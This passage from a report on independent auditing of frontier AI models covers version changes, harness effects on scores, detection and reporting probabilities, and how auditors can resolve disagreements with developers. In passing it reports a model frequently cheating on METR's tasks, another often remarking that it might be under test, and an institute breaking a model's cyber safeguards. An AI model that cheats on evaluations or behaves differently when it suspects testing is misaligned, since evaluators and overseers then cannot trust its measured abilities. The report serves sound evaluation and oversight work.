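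A model's name is a poor way to check that the model tested is the one in use, because developers change models without renaming them. OpenAI notes that the Astra card's scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. The way a model is deployed can change too. On September 29, 2026, less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI added an appendix to the card about Dots, always-on personal agents that run on Astra. A test of Astra in a chat window does not cover an agent that acts through a user's accounts. In April, Transformer reported that Anthropic had blamed bugs for a recent decline in Claude Code.

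An auditor could write: "These findings apply to the version released on September 3, with its filters on and no access to users' accounts. They no longer apply if the developer changes any of these." Findings in the same report can also go out of date at different times. A new filter can invalidate a finding about what customers can get from the model without affecting a finding about the helpful-only model. A finding that a model failed a task can go out of date even if nobody changes the model, because someone may find a better way to use it.

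Brundage and colleagues propose periodic deep audits, extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. Comparing 250 answers from each source suits the monitoring. The auditor saves a set of answers from the public endpoint on the day of the audit, then collects new ones every week and compares them with the saved set. Gao and colleagues found that this method detected even a small amount of extra training more than half the time.

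Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. If each weekly comparison has a 1% chance of flagging an unchanged model, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵², or about 41%. Lowering the rate to 0.1% per check reduces that to about 5%, but the auditor will miss more small changes. After a flag, the auditor should therefore repeat the comparison and ask the developer what, if anything, changed. If a change is confirmed, the auditor should rerun the tests behind the most important conclusions.

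## Whether independent tests are better than the developer's own

An auditor with the right model can still test it badly and understate its abilities. The developer can usually bring out more of its own model's abilities, but it also decides whether to disclose a bad result. Which one's clean report deserves more trust depends on how much ability the auditor's test misses and how often the developer withholds bad results.

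### What the developer can do that an auditor cannot

A developer can fine-tune its model without restriction, give it tools that nobody outside has, and run it for as long as its budget allows. Its staff have watched the model through months of training and know which prompts and settings work well with it. The Frontier Model Forum therefore describes outside assessments as a complement to internal testing rather than a replacement.

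Much of a model's usable skill comes from work the developer does after the main training run. In an early experiment, METR (2024) gave 195 tasks, such as repairing a server or building a simple web service, to agents running on successive versions of GPT-4. The raw model solved 5% of them. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further, solved 30% in nearly the same harness. METR then tried to do better with new prompts, more tools, and a copy of the model trained on 8,947 human ratings to pick the best of eight possible next steps. That raised the score to 38%, a gain that could be due to chance.

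METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so 5% is probably too low, and GPT-4 is long out of date. The experiment still shows why auditors should ask which version they have, because an auditor who received the model before OpenAI's further training would have missed most of what it could soon do. The result is also somewhat encouraging for outside auditors, because METR's own improvements changed little once OpenAI had trained the model competently, though METR expected that substantial room for improvement remained.

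Epoch AI estimated in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* that some improvements made after training match the gains from 5 to 20 times more training compute, at less than 1% of the cost.

Outside evaluators seldom have the staff to test AI systems thoroughly. Starace's *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) reports that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two models in its original study of time horizons, and less on the rest. METR also lacks the capacity to measure every new model promptly and may skip some altogether, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

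### How much the harness changes a score

Starace measured the effect of the harness alone. Five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI attempted 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Each model was supposed to try every question three times in each of three harnesses. The simplest, ReAct, has the model alternate between thinking and acting. Another has it take the roles of planner, actor and reviewer, and the third has it write a complete plan and then carry it out.

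On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst harness, while GPT-5.5's differed by only 6. Starace had predicted, before collecting data, that stronger models would depend less on the harness, but among the Anthropic models, the strongest gained the most from the two more structured harnesses on these questions.

A software fault crashed many of the Claude runs, and the 28-point gap fell to 14 when Starace counted those runs as failures. ReAct also had a different web tool from the other two harnesses, which may explain part of the gap. To stay within budget, Starace left reasoning off for all five models, though most people would turn it on for hard tasks. But gaps this large are not unusual. Starace cites a study in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

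METR's comparison is more encouraging for outside testers. Sceptics had asked whether its general-purpose harnesses made models look weaker than they are in the developers' coding products. METR (2026) therefore ran Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex, and compared the resulting time horizons with those from its own harnesses. To allow for chance, it repeated the comparison on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat METR's harness in 50.7% of them, so the two were about even, and Codex did so in 14.5%. METR worried that Claude Code had run short of tokens, but quadrupling the budget to 32 million barely changed the estimate.

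Both results can be right. METR compared each product with a harness that already suited the model, using ReAct for Opus 4.5 and, for GPT-5, a more elaborate harness that proposes and rates several actions. Starace tested every model with the same three designs. An outsider who tries several harnesses and keeps the best one for each model may therefore score nearly as well as the developer's product, but may score much worse after trying only one. The best harness for one model isn't reliably the best for the next. Opus 4.5 seemed to do better in ReAct on METR's tasks, but ReAct was the worst harness for Opus 4.7 on the harder GAIA questions.

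METR tested the products developers sell, which may be weaker than the setups their researchers use internally. It also did no fine-tuning, so its result does not measure the effect of the developer's biggest advantage.

### What outsiders add

An auditor with no stake in the result has no incentive to stop testing when a dangerous model looks safe. Outsiders may also notice problems that the developer's staff have grown used to. The Frontier Model Forum writes that repeating a developer's tests often reveals subtle problems, such as mistakes in the original setup or scores that depend on small changes in a prompt.

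Outsiders can also test several companies' models in the same way. A developer's comparison can mislead even when every number in it is correct. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it published a table in which the score on a benchmark of scientific computer tasks rose from 29.0% for Opus 5 to 58.7%. Maier (2026), in *Both Columns, One Vendor*, pointed out that Anthropic said it had tested at maximum effort, a setting for how long the model reasons, but had not given the setting for the older model's scores. Maier had no evidence that Anthropic left this out to exaggerate the improvement. An outside tester could make a fair comparison by running both models at the same setting.

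Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software, and that sceptics accused it of exaggerating. The dispute was easier to assess because the UK's AI Security Institute had put several companies' models through the same simulated 32-step attack. *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis of the institute's results, found that Mythos Preview was slightly ahead of the trend in the average number of steps completed, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost exactly on it. The older Opus 4.6 had already completed 28 steps in its best of ten attempts.

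These figures suggest that another company's model posed a similar danger, which Anthropic could not have established by testing only its own. They do not show that Anthropic was wrong about the danger. The institute also plots its results against the number of tokens used, because models get further when they can use more. This comparison is still imperfect, since a token costs much more for some models than for others.

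If a model's weights are public, outsiders can test it without the developer's cooperation. Three of the 15 reports on METR's list of model evaluations involved no company, and all three covered DeepSeek or Qwen models.

Independent tests can also be poor, for example when they use outdated models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited academic papers that evaluate language models. It compared the models they tested with the best public model at the time of the test, using an Epoch AI scale that combines many benchmarks and on which GPT-5 scores 150. The first version, in May 2026, covered 4,766 papers and found a median gap of 10.85 points. The September version covers 18,574 papers and found a median gap of 10.45 points among the 12,668 it could score. That is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap is growing by about 4 points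 a year. About half of the abstracts nonetheless stated their conclusions about "AI" in general.

The headline gap relies heavily on estimated dates, because few papers say when they ran their tests. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the scale, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun the tests on stronger models, so they could not say how many conclusions would change. Their audit compares the models researchers tested with the claims those researchers made, and doesn't compare auditors with developers. It is still a warning to auditors who collect outside evidence from journals, because a paper reporting that "AI" failed a task is weak evidence that a current model would fail it, especially since only 21.2% of the full articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on.

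### When the model outgrows the auditor's tests

The best-equipped outside testers test current models, but they are running out of tasks that are hard enough. In November 2025, METR could still estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at between 75 and 350 minutes. A year later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

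In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to set a quick upper limit on the model's ability. The model solved some tasks that every public model METR had tried had failed, and METR could not set the limit. METR judged that Mythos 5 was likely unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on the trend in earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

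Later that month, OpenAI gave METR considerable help with GPT-5.6 Sol, including the model's raw reasoning, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), and a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex harness (METR, 2026). The measurement was still unreliable because the result depended on how METR scored the model's frequent cheating. Discarding the attempts in which it cheated gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR considered none of its estimates robust. It used benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

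By September, METR was relying mainly on information from the developer. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 primarily from Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic staff member, and background trends. METR supplemented this with a few of its own tests over ten business days. Its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 likewise combined an interview and a questionnaire with a METR test in which the model must speed up the training of a small language model on a limited budget.

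In these cases, METR is independent mostly in how it judges the evidence, because the developer produced much of the data. That judgement is still useful because METR can ask awkward questions and compare the answers with other companies' models. But readers could easily take "independent evaluation" to mean that METR itself measured the ability.

### When both sides examined the same model

Few public comparisons exist of the same model tested by its developer and by an outsider, and their results are mixed. OpenAI reported a higher FrontierMath score for o3 than Epoch AI later measured. But SecureBio's format for the virology test showed an improvement that OpenAI's easier version had hidden, the UK's AI Security Institute broke GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards in six hours, and METR found the miscounted answer in Anthropic's staff survey. The outsiders in those three cases relied on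 a better test format, a new attack and a careful reading of the evidence, and did not have to get more ability out of a model than the developer could.

In its September 22 system card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic stated that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling of its pace of development attributable to AI, and that findings from external testing were consistent with this. METR (2026) had tested the model through an API on five tasks over ten business days, and did not intend to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

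METR investigated from inside Anthropic and published its findings on November 5. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

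Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In its share-offering documents that week, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already met it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report.

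The September and November statements do not strictly contradict each other. They were made six weeks apart, Anthropic's claim depends on the word "sustained", and METR's interval includes rates well below two. But five tasks run through an API could hardly have produced the November finding, which relied on the company's internal records. METR (2026) referred readers of its API-based summary on Mythos 5.2 to the later report for METR's broader understanding. So when a developer writes that outside tests were "consistent" with its claim, the auditor should ask whether those tests could have contradicted it.

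### A calculation of detection and reporting

The numbers below illustrate the trade-off between the developer's stronger test and the auditor's freer reporting. They are assumptions, because nobody has measured how often developers' tests miss dangerous abilities or how often companies withhold bad results.

Suppose a model has a dangerous ability. The developer's test detects it 90% of the time, but 30% of bad results go unreported. The developer's report will be clean if the test misses the ability (probability 0.10) or if the test detects it and the result goes unreported (0.90 × 0.30 = 0.27), for a total probability of 0.37. The auditor's test detects the ability only 60% of the time, but the auditor always reports the result, so the probability of a clean report is 0.40. A clean report from the auditor is slightly weaker evidence of safety than one from the developer.

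If a test detects the ability with probability *d* and a share *u* of bad results goes unreported, a dangerous model gets a clean report with probability 1 − *d*(1 − *u*). With detection rates of 0.9 for the developer's test and 0.6 for the auditor's, the two reports are equally good when 0.9 × (1 − *u*) = 0.6, or *u* = 1/3. If the developer withholds more than a third of its bad results, the auditor's test is better evidence.

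A team acting in good faith can leave a bad result unreported, for example by rerunning a test until the score looks right. There is good evidence of selective reporting on benchmarks, but it does not show how common the practice is in tests of dangerous abilities.

The assumption that the auditor always reports is also optimistic. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR from sharing conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR did not change its conclusions as a result of OpenAI's review, but it told readers not to treat the work as robust oversight. If a tenth of the auditor's bad results went unreported, the probability of a clean report would rise from 0.40 to 0.46.

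An auditor who runs the developer's strong test and reports the result lowers the probability to 0.10. Even if the auditor ran the test less skilfully and detected the ability only 80% of the time, the probability would be 0.20, about half what it is when either side works alone. A developer that expects the auditor to rerun its test also has less to gain from withholding its own result.

These differences affect how much a clean report should reassure a reader. Suppose one in five models of this kind has the dangerous ability, and harmless models always get clean reports. A clean report from the developer then lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 20% to 8.5%. A clean report from the auditor's own test lowers it to 9.1%, and one from the auditor running the developer's test lowers it to 2.4%.

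Reading both the developer's and the auditor's reports helps more when their tests miss different things. Tests share blind spots when they use the same harness or rest on the same mistaken idea of what an attacker needs. The table compares the case where the two tests' misses are unrelated with the extreme case where the auditor's test never detects an ability that the developer's test would miss.

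| What the reader relies on | Probability of a clean report on a dangerous model, if misses are unrelated | The same, in the extreme case |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's report | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Auditor's own test | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Both of these reports | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Developer's test, run by the auditor | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Developer's test and the auditor's own, both run by the auditor | 0.04 | 0.10 |

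The 0.19 has two parts. Both tests miss the ability with probability 0.10. With probability 0.30, only the developer's test detects it, and 30% of those results go unreported, which adds 0.09.

In the bottom row, the auditor's own test is useful only if it can detect something the developer's test would miss. An auditor who already has the developer's test should therefore use the remaining time for something different, such as another harness or tasks written by a specialist who has not seen the developer's tasks.

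### How the two sides can test together

The auditor needs the developer's help to run the developer's test well, but has to control the final run to trust the result. Suppose the auditor writes 150 tasks, gives 50 to the developer's engineers for practice, and keeps 100 secret. The engineers spend a week adjusting the prompts, tools and settings on the practice tasks while the auditor watches and records each change. The auditor then runs the secret tasks without the engineers, once in their harness and once in its own, and uses the higher score. This overstates the model's ability a little, which is safer than understating it when the test measures dangerous abilities.

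If the auditor's harness scores 35% and the engineers' scores 50%, the 15-point gap roughly measures what the auditor's elicitation missed. The auditor can use that figure when interpreting earlier tests of the same model. OpenAI's Codex guide for METR is a more limited form of this help, without the supervised tuning.

The engineers might also hold the model back, deliberately or by not trying very hard. The auditor can ask for the harness the developer used to get the scores in its launch announcement, because the developer had every reason to make that harness strong. The accounting safeguards for direct assistance would also be useful here.

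A shared harness makes the developer's and the auditor's scores easier to compare. Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, is an obvious candidate, since both METR and Starace used it. But a shared harness can also give both sides the same faults. METR found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, and Starace had to patch Inspect before Gemini could combine Google search with other tools. If both sides had such a fault, their scores would agree and both would be too low. Each side should therefore read a sample of the failed runs, and the auditor should keep a second harness.

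Longer access would help with most of these problems. METR had ten business days for the September models, half of what the EU's Code of Practice treats as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues note that more time reduces both false alarms and missed abilities, because evaluators can rerun a surprising result before they report it. The developer's staff would have to spend more time supporting the evaluators, and Charnock and colleagues suggest a dedicated liaison to limit this. But extra time is of little use to outside evaluators who don't have enough staff to use it.

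However good the testing arrangement, a test the model fails gives only a lower bound on what it can do, so the auditor needs to leave a safety margin below the threshold. METR ran its GPT-4 experiment partly to find out how large that margin should be to cover later improvements by the developer and by malicious outsiders, particularly if somebody steals the weights. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, also want margins in companies' danger thresholds, because dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly. Among the 12 companies they assessed, the median score was 17% on analysing and evaluating risk, the part of the assessment that covers thresholds.

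The size of the margin can decide the conclusion. Suppose the threshold is 50% and the auditor measures 38%. Adding the 8 points that METR gained on GPT-4 gives 46%, which is below the threshold. Adding the 28 points between Opus 4.7's best and worst harness gives 66%, which is well above it. An auditor who had the developer's help and tried several harnesses can justify a smaller margin than one who used a single untuned harness.

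The auditor's own record of improvement is a better guide to what further work would add than figures from other models. If the score was 30% after one week, 36% after two and 38% after three, more work of the same kind would probably add little. METR made a similar check by running a test with four times as many tokens. A score that has levelled off can still jump when somebody finds a new technique or fine-tunes the model, so the auditor should list any untried methods.

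However, a margin as large as 28 points below a 50% threshold would prevent the auditor from clearing any model that scored above 22%, and many of those models would be harmless. Developers could fairly object, and the simplest way for them to get a smaller margin would be to give the auditor more help and time.

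## What to do when the developer's and the auditor's results disagree

Suppose a developer tests its model on 150 hacking tasks and reports that the model solved 45, or 30%. An auditor runs the same tasks, and the model solves 60, or 40%. The developer's warning threshold is 38%, so only the auditor's score exceeds it.

Under paragraph .29 of the PCAOB's AS 1105, when evidence from one source is inconsistent with evidence from another, the auditor should do the work needed to resolve the matter and then determine whether it affects other parts of the audit. Averaging the two scores would not satisfy this rule. The average would be 35%, below the threshold, but it would be a fair estimate only if both sides had measured the same thing and differed by chance.

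Gaps this large are unusual on public benchmarks. Epoch AI compared its own runs on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, with scores that eight developers had reported or endorsed. The largest gap was 2.8 points, and none was statistically significant. On coding benchmarks, *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reproduced the published scores, within confidence intervals, for 61 of 66 model-benchmark pairs. Neither comparison covers tests of dangerous abilities, which outsiders can rarely rerun.

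### Five checks, in order

The auditor can do most of the first four checks from records, without running the model.

1. Model version. The auditor compares the exact version and the reasoning setting in both sets of transcripts. In September 2026, OpenAI's launch page for Astra changed an older model's score on a hacking benchmark from 5.5% to 11.5%. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, OpenAI then considered changing it back, because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy.
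2. Items. The auditor matches the tasks one by one. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench problems for its models o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure trouble, as The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports. A model that solved 70% of those 477 could score anything from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500.
3. Harness and spending limit. The auditor compares the tools, memory, time, tokens and number of attempts.
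4. Scoring rule. Epoch AI gives no points on GPQA for an answer in the wrong format. One model, Yi-34B-Chat, scored 15%, although random guessing would get 25%.
5. Chance. The auditor calculates how often luck alone would produce a gap this large.

Chance is the last explanation to check because the calculation assumes that both sides ran the same test. If the developer stopped each run after 30 minutes and the auditor after two hours, the different time limits could have caused the disagreement even if a statistical test cannot rule out chance.

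To test a suspected cause, the auditor changes that one thing and reruns. If the developer's harness solves 58 of the 150 tasks with a two-hour limit, the time limit explains nearly all of the gap. When no single change closes the gap, the auditor should try changes in pairs. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a benchmark on which a script with no language model scored 96.8. The harness did the work that the model was supposed to do, and the scorer checked the form of the answers without checking whether their values were correct. In an experiment with seven models, fixing only one of these two faults did not solve the problem. On a benchmark like this one, the developer's and auditor's scores would also have agreed, but they would have measured little about the model.

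Published reports usually leave out basic settings, so the auditor may not be able to find the cause of a disagreement without the developer's help. When Epoch measured 55% on GPQA for a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had a claimed score of 65%, it attributed the gap to settings but could not identify which ones. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi, 2026) scored papers on whether they disclosed the exact benchmark, the harness, the model's settings, the cost and a breakdown of failures. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38 out of 1, and none disclosed the cost. These five items are worth requesting from a developer.

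### Whether chance explains 45 against 60

The standard error of the difference is √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 150 + 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 150), or about 5.5 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 10 ± 1.96 × 5.5 points, or about −1 to +21. This interval includes zero, so the auditor cannot rule out chance as the cause of the difference. It also includes a difference of 20 points, so the auditor cannot conclude that the two scores agree.

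This formula treats the two runs as if they used unrelated tasks. Both sides ran the same 150, so comparing them task by task may give a clearer answer. Suppose both runs solved 40 tasks, only the developer's run solved another 5, and only the auditor's solved another 20. If the two setups were equally good, each of those 25 tasks would be equally likely to be solved by either run. A split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would then happen about 4 times in 1,000, so luck would be a poor explanation. If instead both runs solved 25 tasks, only the developer's solved another 20, and only the auditor's solved another 35, a split at least that uneven would happen about 6% of the time. The totals are 45 and 60 in both cases, so the auditor needs the developer's result for every task to tell them apart.

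Repeated attempts at one task add less information than new tasks. *sudo L7* (2026), a coding benchmark, gives each model three attempts at each of 60 tasks. At a pass rate of 50%, the margin of error is 7.3 points if the attempts are independent and 12.7 points if a model's three attempts at a task always have the same result. An auditor can't calculate a margin of error without the number of test items. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the Astra system card omits this number for OpenAI's internal test of how often the model makes things up.

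For a dangerous ability, the auditor should proceed on the 40% until somebody explains the gap. If the transcripts show that the 60 successes are genuine, the developer's lower score does not invalidate them. Wrongly using 30% is also the worse mistake, because it could lead to the release of a model that is over the threshold, while wrongly using 40% may delay the developer or require some extra safeguards. Always taking the higher score does bias the estimate upward. If the true rate were 35% in both setups, the higher of two runs would overstate it by about 2 points on average. That bias is small enough to accept, and the developer can end the arrangement early by handing over its transcripts and harness.

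### The o3 gap on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a benchmark OpenAI had funded. It released o3 the following April, and Epoch AI measured about 10% (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*). In *OpenAI’s o3*, Crouse (2025) dates Epoch's result to April 18.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* says OpenAI's o3 results may have differed from Epoch's because OpenAI used a stronger harness, gave the model more computing power while it answered, or ran a different set of problems. OpenAI's set had 180 problems and Epoch's had 290. Others pointed to differences in the model itself. OpenAI said it had tuned the released o3 for speed, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, found it significantly weaker than the December preview, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less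 AGI than originally measured*.

Chance is very unlikely to explain the 15-point gap, which is about four standard errors with test sets of this size. The choice of problems probably cannot explain the whole gap either. A score of 25% on 180 problems means that o3 solved 45. If all 180 were among Epoch's 290, solving the same 45 again and none of the 110 new problems would have given o3 a score of 15.5%, which is higher than the roughly 10% Epoch measured.

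The best-supported explanation for the gap is that OpenAI used more computing power. OpenAI had said in December that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute", and Gülen notes that the results OpenAI published then included a lower figure that matched Epoch's. But Epoch had no part in OpenAI's tests, so it could not separate the effect of computing power from that of the harness or the model version. The results also differed for the smaller o3-mini, for which OpenAI reported 32% and Epoch measured 11%. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes Epoch's explanation, in which Epoch says it lacks "full insight" into OpenAI's methods.

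Both of o3's FrontierMath scores may be accurate. Customers deciding whether to buy o3 needed the 10% score, because they could not get the setup that produced the 25%. If FrontierMath had measured a dangerous ability, an auditor should have used the 25%, because somebody had already reached that score with a version of the model.

### Scores that outsiders checked in 2026

Outsiders did reproduce a developer's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions. In July, OpenAI was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the problem to the official harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old messages instead,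 the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

This account came from OpenAI, which had an obvious interest in the higher number. In September, the benchmark's owner, ARC Prize, ran Astra both ways. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses the provider's own memory features. The second score closely matches OpenAI's launch figure of 99.99%. At low reasoning effort, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%, so an auditor who had used only the standard harness at that setting would have missed most of what Astra can do on this benchmark.

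ARC Prize still defends its standard harness because it gives every company's model the same plain interface, and it now publishes both scores with labels. That suits a leaderboard, but an auditor testing for a dangerous ability should use the higher score.

The evidence on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, is more mixed. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, began its April evaluation by reproducing DeepSeek's own GPQA score. This is a sensible step for any auditor, because a low score could otherwise come from a badly installed model. CAISI then ran benchmarks it had committed to in advance. DeepSeek's figures put the model level with American models about two months old, but CAISI's put it about eight months behind.

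DeepSeek V4 scored within a point of Claude Opus 4.6 on GPQA and beat it on three mathematics tests. But V4 scored 44% to Opus's 60% on CAISI's unpublished coding test, and 46% to Opus's 63% on ARC-AGI-2's semi-private puzzles. DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks, contamination of public benchmarks, or a harness that suited V4 badly could each produce this pattern. CAISI used one generic harness for the tests in which the model acts over many steps, and acknowledges that its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other testers'. Anyone can download V4 and test it with a different harness, but outsiders cannot repeat the most informative comparison because only CAISI has the coding test.

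Sometimes a developer's figure changes before anyone can check it. OpenAI's page listed Claude Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score as 87.8% and then 78% on the afternoon of Astra's launch, and as 83% by the next day. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points with the exact model version, harness and run. An auditor should keep a dated copy of the figure being checked, since the developer may revise it before the audit ends.

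### What the direction of a gap suggests

If the auditor's score is lower than the developer's, either the auditor elicited the model badly or the developer overstated the result. The auditor can help tell which by running the developer's harness. If the score then rises to the developer's figure, the auditor's harness was too weak. If it rises on the developer's tasks but not on new ones of equal difficulty, the auditor should suspect contamination. If it stays low even on the developer's tasks, with the same version and settings, the developer may have published a lucky run or made a mistake. For a dangerous ability, the developer's higher figure should stand unless the auditor finds a fault in it, because the developer has no reason to exaggerate a danger that could delay its release.

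If the auditor's test gives the model a higher score on a dangerous ability than the developer's did, the developer's test probably missed something. The auditor first reads the successful transcripts, because cheating or a scoring error could also have raised the score. The auditor then follows the second half of paragraph .29 and considers what else the discrepancy affects. If a 30-minute limit held the model back on the hacking tasks, the auditor checks which other tests in the system card used the same limit. Those scores may also be too low, and the auditor should rerun the tests closest to a threshold. If the developer's records show that staff saw a score of 40% but published 30%, the auditor has to reconsider every staff answer accepted without a check.

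### Accept, extend, qualify or decline

The sample sentences below continue the hacking example.

| Outcome | When it fits | Sample sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The auditor has found the cause, and it does not undermine the developer's result | "Our scoring program had passed 16 wrong answers. After we corrected it, the model solved 44 of 150 tasks, which is consistent with the developer's 45." |
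| Extend the work | The gap is unexplained, and a further test could explain it | "We are rerunning the developer's harness with a two-hour limit. Until we have the results, we are treating the model as above the threshold." |
| Qualify | One result is still in doubt, but the rest of the evidence is sound | "Except for any increase in the hacking score that longer runs would have shown, the system card fairly reports the model's dangerous abilities." |
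| Decline to conclude | The auditor cannot resolve the gap, and the claim depends on it | "The developer did not let us use its harness or read its transcripts. We could not explain the gap, so we express no conclusion on whether the model is below the threshold." |

If the further work confirms the 40%, the auditor reports that the model is above the threshold and that the developer's claim is wrong. Accountants call this an adverse opinion.

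The qualified sentence follows PCAOB's *AS 3105*, which requires "except" or "exception" and rejects "subject to" as not clear or forceful enough. The exception must also describe what might be wrong with the accounts, not just the gap in the auditor's work. "Except for the limits on our testing time" would break this rule because it wouldn't tell readers that the hacking score might be too low. The reasons for the qualification go in a separate paragraph immediately after the opinion.

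METR's March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage report begins one sentence with "Overall, we agree with Anthropic" and raises its doubts in the next, which starts with "However". Quoting only the first sentence makes a qualified conclusion look unqualified. The accounting form makes such selective quotation harder because it puts the exception in the same sentence as the conclusion. METR does label the objections it dropped after Anthropic's private messages, so readers can tell where it relied on evidence they cannot read.

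The PCAOB says an auditor should ordinarily decline to give an opinion when the client imposes restrictions that significantly limit the audit. By the same rule, if a developer blocked the decisive rerun, the auditor would ordinarily give no opinion, rather than an opinion with a mild exception. But a developer that expects a bad finding may prefer no opinion, so the auditor should still publish the 40% figure next to the refusal.

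Auditors can also decline to give an assessment when nobody has obstructed them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, in a passage quoted by gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*, reports that Apollo Research found no egregious misalignment in preliminary testing, but that the model's outputs often mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo judged that it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, and it did not give a formal assessment.
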